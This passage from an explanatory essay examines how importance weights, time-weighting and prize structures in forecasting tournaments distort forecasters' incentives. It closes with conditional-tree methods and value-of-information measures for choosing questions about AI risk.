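The proof fails if the weight depends on something that is still uncertain when the forecaster answers. Suppose a question asks whether a legislature will pass a certain AI safety bill this year. The organiser will count the question five times if a major AI incident occurs and once otherwise, because the bill would matter more after an incident. A forecaster thinks an incident is 20% likely, and she gives the bill a 60% chance of passing after an incident and 10% otherwise.

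| | Chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, bill passes | 12% | 5 |
| Incident, bill fails | 8% | 5 |
| No incident, bill passes | 8% | 1 |
| No incident, bill fails | 72% | 1 |

Her honest answer is 12% plus 8%, or 20%. But for any report $r$, her expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[wy]\,S(r,1)+\mathbb{E}[w(1-y)]\,S(r,0).$$

Apart from a constant factor of $\mathbb{E}[w]$, this is the penalty she would expect if the weight were fixed and the chance of a yes were $\mathbb{E}[wy]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Her best report under any strictly proper score is therefore

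$$r^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[wy]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}=\frac{5(0.12)+1(0.08)}{5(0.20)+1(0.80)}=\frac{0.68}{1.80}\approx 38\%.$$

Her expected Brier penalty is 0.48 if she says 20% and 0.42 if she says 38%.

Rewriting the formula as $r^*=q+\mathrm{Cov}(w,y)/\mathbb{E}[w]$ shows when a varying weight does harm. If the bill's chances were the same with or without an incident, the covariance would be zero and an honest report would still score best. If an incident made a yes less likely, she would score best by reporting too low a number. For example, a regulator might have a 60% chance of approving a new model in a quiet year and a 10% chance after an incident. The honest answer is then 50%, but the report that scores best is 32%. The formula also covers, as a special case, weights that depend on the question's own outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma that Lerch and colleagues describe.

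Readers can't easily undo this distortion. Someone who thinks the bill has a 38% chance whatever happens would also report 38%, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether someone believes 20% or 38%.

The simplest fix is to set the weight at its expected value, here 1.8. This makes honesty the best strategy again, but the question no longer counts for more after an incident. A better fix is to ask separately for the bill's chance of passing if there is an incident and if there isn't. The organiser then scores only the forecast whose condition came true, with a weight of 5 if there was an incident and 1 if there wasn't. The weight is constant within each condition, so the forecaster does best by giving their honest estimates of 60% and 10%.

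*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) offers a third repair that works for a wide range of improper scores. The organiser asks for the forecaster's honest beliefs, works out which report would give her the best expected score under those beliefs, and scores that report instead. Here she would submit all four probabilities in the table, and the organiser would calculate 38% and apply the varying weight to it. She can't gain by lying, because the organiser has already made the best adjustment for her.

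Under this method, any other set of beliefs that leads to 38% would get the same score, so she has no reason to be careful about which set she submits. Splitting the question avoids that problem. Brehmer and Gneiting's method also can't repair scores that have no best report to calculate.

### Weights set in hindsight, by the forecaster or by the crowd

An organiser might ask 200 questions in January and let a panel decide in December which ones were important. Even a fair panel could distort the answers. If serious cyberattacks happen that year, the panel will probably give questions about cyberattacks more weight. A forecaster can predict in January that the weight will depend on whether such attacks happen, so she has the same reason to shade her answers as she did with the bill.

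Weights that organisers fix in advance but keep secret are usually harmless, unless they carry information about the answers. A ministry might put a heavy weight on a question because its intelligence staff expect a yes. A forecaster who suspects this can improve her expected score by reporting a probability above her own estimate, since the question will count for more when the answer is yes. Publishing the weight solves this problem because she can treat it as evidence, revise her estimate and report the revised estimate honestly.

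Weights that depend on the forecaster's own answer can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose an organiser wants to emphasise alarming questions and weights each one by the probability the forecaster gives. If she gives probability $r$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her penalty is $r(r-y)^2$. The penalty is always zero if she answers 0%, so the scheme rewards forecasters for denying every risk, including those they think are likely.

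Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the score for a forecast of a quantity is the squared error divided by the variance that the forecaster states. This rewards forecasters for overstating their uncertainty, though it sounds like a fair allowance for difficult questions. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI incidents will cost a country $100 million next year, with a standard deviation of $50 million. She expects a score of 1 if she reports that standard deviation, and 0.01 if she claims it is $500 million. She can always improve her score by claiming to be even less certain, so this is one of the scores without a best report. If the organiser caps the variance, everyone does best by stating the maximum, and the ranking is then the same as under ordinary squared error.

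Letting the crowd set the weight can also reward dishonest answers, though less obviously. Suppose an organiser counts a question four times if the crowd's probability passes 50% before the question closes, taking this as a sign that the question is serious. Crowds pass 50% more often for events that are going to happen. A forecaster who believes an event is 20% likely might expect the crowd to pass 50% in 80% of cases if the event happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average weight is then 3.4 if the event happens and 1.3 if it doesn't, so she gets her best expected score by reporting about 40%. The organiser could avoid this by setting the weight from the crowd's forecast before she answered, as long as she can see that forecast.

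### Dividing by the questions answered

Some sites might prefer to divide each forecaster's weighted total by the combined weight of the questions she answered. Once she has chosen her questions, honest forecasts still give her the best expected score. But she can raise her average by skipping questions on which she expects to score badly. Sempere and Lawsen criticised unweighted averages for the same problem, and importance weights make it worse.

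Suppose her average Brier score is 0.09 on questions with a total weight of 100. She is considering whether to answer another question, about an event with a true chance of 40%, on which even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.24. If the question has a weight of 1, answering it raises her expected average to 0.0915. If it has a weight of 20, her expected average rises to 0.115. The weight the organiser added to show that the question matters therefore gives her a stronger reason to skip it.

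The organiser can prevent this by dividing by the total weight of all questions, including skipped ones, and scoring each skipped question as a 50% forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.25. An honest forecaster never expects to do worse than 0.25, so she never expects to lose by answering. She has most to gain by answering the heavily weighted questions. However, a heavy weight on an easy question gives everyone who answers it a large and undeserved advantage over those who don't.

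### Weighting the days within a question

Forecasters can usually revise their answers while a question is open, so an organiser must also decide how much each day counts. Merkle and Hartman (2018) report in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the organisers of IARPA's geopolitical tournament averaged each competitor's daily scores within a question and then averaged across questions. This gave every question the same total weight, so a day on a question open for a week counted for much more than a day on one open for months.

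Each question closed as soon as the event happened, or at the deadline if it didn't, so the number of days, and therefore the weight of each day, depended on the outcome. Suppose a question can stay open for 100 days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening, with every day equally likely. The first day's forecast counts for 1/100 of the question if the event doesn't happen, but about 1/19 on average if it does, because the question may close early. By the formula above, a forecaster who believes 20% gets the best expected score by saying 56% on the first day. Metaculus's rule for its Moon-landing question avoids this problem because it in effect divides by the planned number of days.

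Days without a forecast cause another problem. The usual Brier score in tournament research averages only over the days after a forecaster's first forecast, so she can wait until news reports have made the answer nearly certain and then score almost perfectly. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, compared several remedies using public data from the Good Judgment Project, covering 9,694 forecasters, 498 questions and 414,168 scores.

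One remedy fills each missing day with the average score of those who had answered by then. Forecasters can still gain by waiting, because the others usually improve over time. A second remedy fills the missing days with the score a forecaster would get for giving every answer the same probability. Schuler and colleagues recommend doing this and also giving later days more weight. In the simplest version, day 2 counts twice as much as day 1, and day 90 counts ninety times as much. On a 90-day question, the last 30 days carry 55% of the weight and the first 30 carry 11%.

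They reason that forecasting gets easier as information arrives, so a late mistake is a worse sign of a forecaster's skill than an early one. Someone who is right at first and wrong at the end was probably lucky. They also advise setting these weights in advance, because forecasters need to know the incentives when they answer, instead of estimating them later from newspaper coverage, internet searches or the spread of people's forecasts. If the weights and closing date are fixed beforehand, the time-weighted score is strictly proper. If a question can close early, the organiser still has to divide by the planned total weight.

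In the tournament data, penalising missing days affected scores far more than weighting the days did. When Schuler and colleagues regressed the scores on one another, the coefficients linking the usual Brier score to the alternatives were 0.63 to 0.69. The coefficient linking the version with equal weights to the one with steadily rising weights was 0.99, not significantly different from 1. An organiser who already penalises missing days would therefore change little by adding rising weights.

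A well-known conclusion about how to improve forecasters depended on the score used. Under the usual Brier score, probability training and working in teams were both associated with slightly better forecasts. Under the scores that penalized days without a forecast, neither was. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings may take time and delay people's first answers.

They prefer the rising weights partly because superforecasters stood out most clearly under them. This is weaker support than it seems, because superforecasters tend to be diligent, and a score that penalises late starts will favour them even if their judgment is no better. In the simulations by Schuler and colleagues, the time-weighted scores had no advantage when late starts were unrelated to forecasting ability. A busy expert on AI law who begins a month late would lose points for the missed month, though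 her absence is little evidence of how well she understands AI law.

Weights that rise over time also suit a search for talented forecasters better than a user who has to act early. If a regulator must decide by day 30 whether to delay a release, forecasts after day 30 have no value for that decision. The organiser could put all the weight on days 1 to 30, and forecasters would still get their best expected score by answering honestly.

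### Where the weights could come from

One way to weight a question is to estimate what an error would cost and divide that by the square of the error, which is its expected Brier penalty. Suppose a ministry estimates that an error of ten percentage points would cost it $2 million on a question about chip exports and $50 million on a question about AI-run cyberattacks. Dividing each cost, in millions of dollars, by $0.1^2$ gives weights of 200 and 5,000, a ratio of 1 to 25.

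This assumes that costs rise with the square of the error. On the cyberattack question, an error of twenty points would have to cost $200 million and an error of one point $0.5 million. The squared relationship may be roughly right when the decision is how many security staff to hire, because a small change in the forecast leads to a small change in hiring. It also assumes that overestimates cost as much as underestimates.

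Users will disagree about how much each question matters, but an organiser doesn't have to pick one set of weights. Honest answers give the best expected total score under every set of fixed weights, so the organiser can publish one ranking with an insurer's weights and another with a regulator's. A forecaster who cares about both rankings has no reason to change her answers.

However, a single weight for each question can't express a decision threshold, as forecasters A and B from the earlier example show. A's error on the safer releases (5% instead of 15%) added only a quarter as much to the Brier score as B's error on the riskier ones. If an organiser could identify the safer releases in advance and gave them more than four times the weight of the others, B would rank first, as a company with a 10% threshold would want.

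But that weight would also penalise a forecaster who said 25% for the safer releases exactly as much as A, although 25% leads the company to test them and 5% doesn't. The two penalties stay equal under any weight, because the weight multiplies both by the same number. An organiser who wants to penalise the two errors differently needs a score that treats thresholds differently within the question.

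The decision-level scores described earlier do this, and Dawid and Musio show that almost any decision problem yields one. The organiser can use such a score for each question and multiply it by a fixed weight, but errors that don't change the user's action still won't affect the score.

Scores for forecasts of quantities can have a similar weakness. According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), a score that counts only outcomes above some level generally ignores how forecasts differ below that level. The paper fixes this by adding some of the ordinary score. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes that a sum of proper scores is strictly proper if at least one of them is strictly proper. An organiser could therefore score forecasters on the loss from the decision plus, say, a tenth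 of the Brier score, which would give them a small reason to get the probability right even when it doesn't affect the decision.

### Levinstein and Janda on importance

Philosophers have argued over varying weights for a different reason. Accuracy-first epistemology, also called epistemic utility theory, holds that accuracy is ultimately what makes degrees of belief good. Its supporters try to derive the rules of rational belief from this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces the method to traditional decision theory, which uses the value of outcomes to derive rules for choosing.

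One such argument is meant to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't has a total Brier score of 0.52 whatever the weather. Someone who is 50% confident of each always scores 0.50, so the first person is certain to be less accurate. The argument works only if the measure of accuracy is proper. If a ball is drawn from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball, and the measure is the distance from the truth instead of its square, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero is certain to do better than one who gives each a third.

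Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues that this programme can't account for importance. It is better to be right about fundamental physics than about whether someone wore wool socks on 8 January 2004. Fixed weights can express that, but importance often depends on how the world turns out. Details of Lyndon Johnson's boyhood are worth knowing because he became president, and they would hardly matter if he had lost his second Senate race, as he nearly did. Levinstein also imagines Dave, who wants to understand humanity's most important problem. The facts that matter most to Dave are about machine learning if AI threatens extinction, but about crop yields if famine is the greatest cause of misery.

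Levinstein proves that no measure can allow for this while also being proper, adding up the scores of separate beliefs, always improving as beliefs move closer to the truth, and changing smoothly. The proof moves a little probability between two possible worlds where a claim is true but differs in importance. The claim is as likely as before, but the degree of belief with the best expected score changes. With the AI bill, moving four percentage points from "no incident, bill passes" to "incident, bill passes" leaves the bill's chance at 20% but raises the best report from 38% to 43%, whereas under a proper measure the best report would be 20% both times.

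Levinstein considers two ways to avoid the problem. One is to deny that importance varies between worlds, which he finds implausible. The other is to stop adding up the scores of separate beliefs. He objects that nobody knows whether a suitable measure exists that doesn't add them up, and that being right about Johnson's birthplace seems to have its own value whatever else a person believes. He tentatively concludes that accuracy-first epistemology can't capture everything that makes beliefs valuable.

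Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, accepts the theorem but tries to get around it. Levinstein multiplied a proper score by varying weights and got an improper one. Janda instead adapts Brehmer and Gneiting's repair, choosing an improper score that becomes proper when multiplied by the weights.

Janda uses the Sleeping Beauty problem as an example. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. If her inaccuracy counts at every waking, tails has twice the weight of heads, and the belief in heads with the best expected score is a third. Janda's rule scores a belief of one half as if it were a third, and shifts every other belief accordingly, except 0 and 1, which stay the same. A belief of one half, the coin's actual chance of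 landing heads, then has the best expected score.

Shifting the beliefs requires the probability the rule is supposed to reward. A reviewer raised this worry, and Janda admits that the requirement is "a demanding assumption" he doesn't know how to avoid. He also notes that supporters of the accuracy-first view often take this probability to be the person's own.

Levinstein asked for one measure that would work for every set of probabilities, but Janda builds a new measure for each set. If the probabilities are those of the person being scored, two people who are both 20% confident of the same claim, in the same world, can get different accuracy scores for it because they disagree about something else. Janda's rule meets the conditions as he defines them, but using it means giving up much of the idea that each belief has its own accuracy.

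## What importance weights do to effort, noise and prizes

Fixed weights change which questions a forecaster chooses to research, but not what she should say once she has done the research. Under the Brier score, research improves her expected score by the variance of the probabilities she might hold afterwards. If some reading will move her from 50% to either 30% or 70%, with equal chances, her expected score improves by $0.2^2$, or 0.04.

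Suppose she has six hours for three questions, and the benefit builds up evenly over the hours in the table.

| Question | What research would do to her forecast | Expected Brier gain | Hours needed | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign election | 50% becomes 30% or 70% | 0.04 | 2 | 0.020 |
| Chip exports | 40% becomes 20% or 60% | 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 |
| AI-run cyberattack | 15% becomes 5% or 25% | 0.01 | 5 | 0.002 |

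To get the best score, she should spend each hour on the question where the weight times the gain per hour is highest. With equal weights, she spends two hours on the election, four on chip exports and none on the cyberattack. If the cyberattack question has a weight between 5 and 10 and the others stay at 1, she moves the four hours from chip exports to the cyberattack. Above 10, she spends five hours on the cyberattack and one on the election. The ministry in the earlier example, which weighted cyberattacks 25 times as heavily as chip exports, would get the research it wanted.

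Questions about small risks need far larger weights. Research that shows whether a 1% risk is really 0.5% or 1.5% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.000025. If that research took two hours, the question would need a weight of 1,600 to compete with the election question for the forecaster's time. If a forecaster expects to learn nothing from researching a question, no weight will give them a reason to do it.

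### How much work a weight buys

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, modelled research as coin-flipping. A forecaster must predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin, and today she can flip the same coin as often as she likes for a fixed cost per flip. Each flip teaches her less than the one before, so she stops when the next would improve her expected score by less than it costs. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, a cost of $c$ per flip and a Brier score with weight $w$, their formula gives roughly

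$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{w\,p(1-p)}{c}}$$

flips. With a fair coin and a cost of 0.0001, she flips about 50 times and her typical error is 7 percentage points. A weight of 4 buys 100 flips and an error of 5 points. A weight of 100 buys 500 flips and an error of about 2 points. The work grows with the square root of the weight, and the error shrinks only with its fourth root.

The formula also shows that a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score will flip a coin that lands heads 1% of the time about a fifth as often as a fair coin. Under the log score, the number of flips is the same for every coin. The two scores differ little when averaged over all coins. When Neyman and colleagues put them on the same scale, the average error exceeded the lowest possible by about 3% under the log score and about 10% under the Brier score. Research is less dependable than flipping a coin, because a forecaster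 may learn nothing from ten hours of reading about AI accidents.

An organiser with a fixed budget can't raise every weight. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a single question, the proper score that rewards research most within a fixed range of scores has a kink at the probability everyone starts from. If that probability is 1%, the score works like a bet. A forecaster who reports more than 1% gains 1 point if the event happens and loses 1/99 of a point if it doesn't, while one who reports less scores zero either way. Finding out whether the risk is 0.5% or 1.5% adds 0.0025 points on average, about a hundred times as much as under the Brier score.

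Like the decision-level scores described earlier, the kinked score gives forecasts of 1.1% and 90% the same score unless the organiser adds a little of the Brier score. The organiser also has to know the starting probability. Li and colleagues proved that when the organiser doesn't know it, the Brier score's worst case is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Averaging over many questions can also weaken the reward for research. Suppose there are 20 questions, each a toss-up, and one round of research has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the answer to each. With kinked scores and a maximum total of 1, the research raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.025 if the score is averaged over the questions, and by 0.32 if she can choose which one question to be scored on after doing the research. Letting her choose suits a teacher who wants students to study the whole course, but it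 suits a ministry less well, because she will choose the question she found easiest, which may not be the one the ministry needs.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) models a forecaster who decides separately whether to work on each task. To get her to research a single toss-up question, the prize must be at least twice the cost of the research, divided by the chance that the research reveals the answer. If the research costs $500 of her time and succeeds half the time, the prize must be at least $2,000. If it succeeds one time in ten, the minimum is $10,000. A few hard questions can therefore use up a whole budget, and the organiser may have to drop some. When the total score is fairly predictable, choosing tasks by their value per unit of cost works well, which is much the same rule the forecaster uses to divide her six hours.

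### When one question decides the ranking

The weight that attracts research to a question also gives that question more power over the ranking. Suppose luck affects the gap between two forecasters' scores independently on each question, and by about the same amount. A weighted average then contains as much luck as an unweighted average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

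questions. This is the effective number of questions. With 99 questions of weight 1 and one of weight 100, it is $199^2/10{,}099$, or about 3.9. The heavy question has half the total weight but contributes 99% of the luck.

Suppose the better forecaster leads by 0.02 per question on average, and luck typically moves the gap on one question by 0.2. Over 100 equally weighted questions, she has about an 84% chance of finishing ahead. The weight of 100 reduces the effective number of questions to 3.9, which lowers her chance to about 58% if luck follows a bell curve. That weight makes the score reflect what the ministry cares about, which equal weights mostly fail to do, but it also makes the score much less reliable.

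Capping the weight recovers most of the reliability.

| Weight of the important question (the other 99 have weight 1) | Its share of the total weight | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 5% | 87 |
| 10 | 9% | 60 |
| 25 | 20% | 21 |
| 100 | 50% | 3.9 |

It is usually better to ask more questions about the important subject. If twenty questions on that subject have weight 5 and eighty others have weight 1, the subject gets 56% of the weight and the effective number of questions is still 56. But the effective number is that high only if the twenty are independent. If one surprise about AI progress settles them all, as largely happened with the XPT's AI benchmarks, they act like a single question of weight 100, and the effective number falls to about 3.2.

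The formula can also exaggerate the luck in a question about a rare event. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives the AI model a 3% chance of a dangerous flaw, and her rival gives it 1%. With a weight of 100, she falls behind by 0.08 points if there is no flaw and gains 3.9 if there is. Luck on 99 questions like the gym visit adds up to about 1 point either way, so the heavy weight would hardly affect the ranking 97% of the time and would probably decide it the other 3%.

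Another compromise is to rank forecasters separately by topic. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site keeps a leaderboard for each tournament, and others for different time periods and kinds of contribution. A ministry could compare a ranking on twenty AI questions with one on a hundred mixed questions, and trust a forecaster more if she did well on both. An organiser could also use one set of weights for pay and another for the ranking. Paying forecasters in proportion to a score that weights the cyberattack question heavily would encourage them to research it. Luck on that question would then affect their pay in a given year, but a ranking with capped weights would still give the ministry a fair idea of whom to hire.

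### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Honesty gives a forecaster the best expected score, but misreporting can give her a better chance of winning a prize for first place. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event, which one believes has an 80% chance of happening and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

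The data-science site Kaggle ran a contest in 2017 to predict college basketball results, and the winner thought this way. He told the organisers that he had modelled what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions about quantities, in which one contestant knew the true distributions and faced 30 less accurate rivals. If she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of her answers raised that to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller once there were about ten questions. But in another simulation with 30 questions and 100 contestants, the perfect forecaster reached the top five only about 10% of the time, while some groups whose estimates were slightly off did so about 15% of the time, because their scores varied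 more and so were more likely to be among the very highest.

A heavy weight brings back the problems of a short contest. Suppose 20 equally good contestants all think the question with weight 100 has a 30% chance of a yes. A contestant who honestly says 30% is penalised 9 points if the answer is no and 49 if it is yes. One who says 0% is penalised nothing for a no and 100 points for a yes. Her expected penalty rises from 21 to 30, but 70% of the time she gains 9 points on everybody else. If luck on the other 99 questions typically separates two contestants by about 2 points, that lead will usually win her the contest, so her chance of first place rises from 5% to nearly 70%. With a weight of 1, the same lie would gain her only 0.09 points, far less than the typical difference due to luck. Once the others notice, they will exaggerate too, and the organiser will get the least honest answers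 on the most important question.

Adding more questions doesn't always restore honesty either. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who knows much more than her rivals may be more likely to win if she hedges by reporting probabilities closer to 50% than she believes. Suppose she knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she reports 90%, she beats them when more than 70% of the events go the way she expects. If she reports 70%, she beats them when more than 60% do. With ten questions and one rival, hedging raises her chance of winning from about 96% to 99%, counting a tie as half a win, but anyone who reads her forecasts sees 70% when she knows the chance is 90%.

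Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be nearly honest if each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about both the outcomes and what the other will forecast. These conditions may well hold in a geopolitical tournament with a moderate number of questions and evenly matched contestants. They are less likely to hold when one question carries half the weight.

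### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if its rules always pick the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. Their remedy is to add chance. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of the $n$ contestants starts with a $1/n$ chance of the prize on a question. With scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, contestant $i$'s chance becomes

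$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(\text{own score}-\text{average score of the others}\right).$$

A contestant can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by forecasting honestly. For several questions, ELF averages these chances. The organiser could weight that average by importance, and with fixed weights honest forecasting would still be the best strategy.

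The drawback is that the best forecaster rarely wins. With $n$ entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 4% chance in a contest with 50 entrants. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But I-ELF works only if the questions are independent and forecasters believe they are, which is doubtful when many of the questions depend on the pace of AI progress.

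Heavy weights would also undo I-ELF's advantage. If winning the lottery on one question earned 100 points and winning each of the other 99 earned 1, whoever won the 100-point lottery would win the contest, and contestants would have no reason to work on the other questions.

Both versions need scores with fixed upper and lower limits, which rules out the ordinary log score. Under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest forecasts can reliably favour the forecaster with the better expected log score. This is a problem for forecasting AI risk, because the log score distinguishes between small probabilities much better than the Brier score does.

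Paying everyone in proportion to their score would avoid the lottery, but Witkowski and colleagues note that one large prize attracts more publicity and is simpler to pay. Sempere and Lawsen add that in any lottery, people have little reason to do the work if a much better forecast earns only a few more tickets, and a reason to gamble again if it earns many more. Prestige can also matter more than the money. Only the top 1% on a Metaculus leaderboard get a gold medal, so a forecaster who wants one has some reason to exaggerate even without a cash prize.

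### How platforms weight questions now

Metaculus divides its prize money less steeply than a winner-takes-all contest. According to its *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, each forecaster wins money in proportion to the square of their total Peer score. The older system had sometimes given one person more than 90% of the prize pool, which discouraged the others. Squaring still rewards some gambling. A forecaster who is certain to score 100 points earns 10,000 shares of the pool. A forecaster with equal chances of scoring 20 or 160 points averages only 90 points but earns 13,000 shares on average.

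The weights in Metaculus tournaments mostly stop overlapping questions from counting several times. Five near-copies of a question might each get a weight of one fifth. The site's old points system gave more weight to questions that more people had answered. Metaculus dropped that system partly because those weights made the points hard to interpret.

When Sempere and Lawsen examined Good Judgment Open in 2021, the site multiplied a forecaster's score on each question by the share of the time it was open that she had a forecast in place. A question that closed early still counted in full, which rewarded forecasters for starting with probabilities that were too high, as in IARPA's tournament. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during that tournament, but the other participants had voted against fixing it.

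None of these weights reflects how much a wrong answer would harm a decision-maker. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) combined questions on AI, US politics, international affairs and culture in one contest with a $10,000 prize pool. Only the forecasts in place on 17 January counted towards the prizes, so a contestant who spent the rest of the year researching the AI questions could improve her standing on the site's leaderboards but couldn't win any more money.

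## Choosing questions by what their answers would change

Weighting questions by importance doesn't help if nobody has asked the important ones. This happens often with AI risk, because the questions people most want answered are the hardest to settle. For example, it matters enormously whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but the answer will come too late for anyone to use. Forecasters can instead ask whether a model will pass some exam by next summer, which will have a clear answer in time, but that answer may hardly help a government decide what to do.

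In a 2022 report written before the XPT, Karger and colleagues described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They recommended combining questions that resolve soon but have a doubtful link to the long-run danger with questions about the danger itself that take decades to resolve. To connect the two, they looked for early warning signs. In one of their scenarios, AI causes major disruption to office work by about 2040. Experts had nominated three early signs of this in 2015, trying to pick ones that were closely related to the outcome but not to one another. The XPT's four AI benchmarks were too closely related to one another to meet that second criterion, since a single surprise about language models largely settled all of them.

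Karger and colleagues admitted that they had no objective way to tell whether experts pick good signs. They wanted a way to compare questions before any resolved.

### The Evidence Ratio

They proposed arranging questions in a conditional tree, which starts with a near-term event, branches according to whether it happens, and ends with the outcome people care about. Their example starts with whether an AI system will score above 70% on APPS, a programming test, by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. A useless tree starts with whether the Red Sox will win baseball's World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way. (The numbers are illustrative.)

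For a first event $A$ and a later outcome $X$, the Evidence Ratio is

$$\frac{\left|\text{mean }P(X\mid A)-\text{mean }P(X\mid \text{not }A)\right|}{\varepsilon+\tfrac12\left(\text{SD}_{A}+\text{SD}_{\text{not }A}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the forecasters' average probability of $X$ if $A$ happens and their average if it doesn't. The denominator is how much they disagree in each case, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rapid growth at 40%, 45% and 50% if the AI passes the test, and at 5%, 10% and 15% if it fails. The averages are 35 points apart and each standard deviation is 5 points, so the ratio is about 7, compared with about zero for the Red Sox.

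The ratio takes no account of how likely $A$ is, an issue Karger and colleagues raised in a footnote. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would dramatically raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below 0.001%, so a question about it would almost certainly resolve no and nobody would learn anything from it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea would raise the risk only slightly, but they are far more likely. The ratio also falls when forecasters start with different probabilities. If a sceptic would go from 0.1% to 0.5% and a worried expert from 10% to 50%, the question matters a great deal to both, but the gap between their forecasts makes the ratio low.

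### Twenty-four interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on AI-caused extinction in *Conditional Trees* and replaced the Evidence Ratio with a measure that includes how likely each answer is. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Most of the experts worked on AI risk, and 13 of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%.

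Interviewers first asked for that probability. They then asked the interviewee to name an event that could happen by about 2030, was at least 10% likely, and would raise the probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named a second for about 2050 and a third for about 2070. People who started with a very high estimate could name reassuring events instead. Anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions would receive $1,000.

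The interviewees mostly supplied ideas, which the institute's staff turned into questions with rules for settling them. One expert suggested the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The staff wrote a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. That question will be easy to settle, but it measures Carlsmith's confidence rather than whether the AI exists. When an event seemed too unlikely, the staff sometimes loosened the conditions to make a yes realistically possible.

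This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely a yes answer was and how it would change their belief in AI-caused extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these judgments, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a smaller set for closer study. They then asked the superforecasters to spend about twenty minutes on each of 13 interview questions and 10 popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also rated a few questions each.

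### How much an answer would teach

Write $c$ for the event in the question and $U$ for extinction from AI. A forecaster states $P(U)$, $P(c)$ and $P(U\mid c)$. The probability of extinction if $c$ doesn't happen then follows, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to $P(U)$. The study's measure of value of information (VOI) is

$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid c),\,P(U)\bigr)+P(\text{not }c)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid \text{not }c),\,P(U)\bigr),$$

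$$\text{where}\quad D(r,p)=r\ln\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty a forecaster should expect on the log score for still saying $p$ when the evidence now supports $r$. The same formula gave the earlier penalty of 0.036 for saying 0.38% when 3% is right. VOI averages the expected penalty over the two possible answers to the other question. It measures how much a forecaster expects her log score on extinction to improve once she knows that answer.

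Someone who is almost sure that AI won't cause extinction can't expect to learn much from any question. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divided each VOI by the largest that person could have, which is the VOI of learning for certain whether extinction will happen:

$$-P(U)\ln P(U)-\bigl(1-P(U)\bigr)\ln\bigl(1-P(U)\bigr).$$

The result is a percentage of the maximum, or the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

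One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. This person thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of their money, elections or the internet by 2030, but that a yes would raise their extinction forecast to 10%. A yes contributes $0.005\times0.367$, or about 0.0018, to the question's score. A no would lower the forecast to about 0.05% and contributes another 0.0002. The total is about 25% of 0.0079, the maximum score for someone at 0.1%.

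### What the ratings showed

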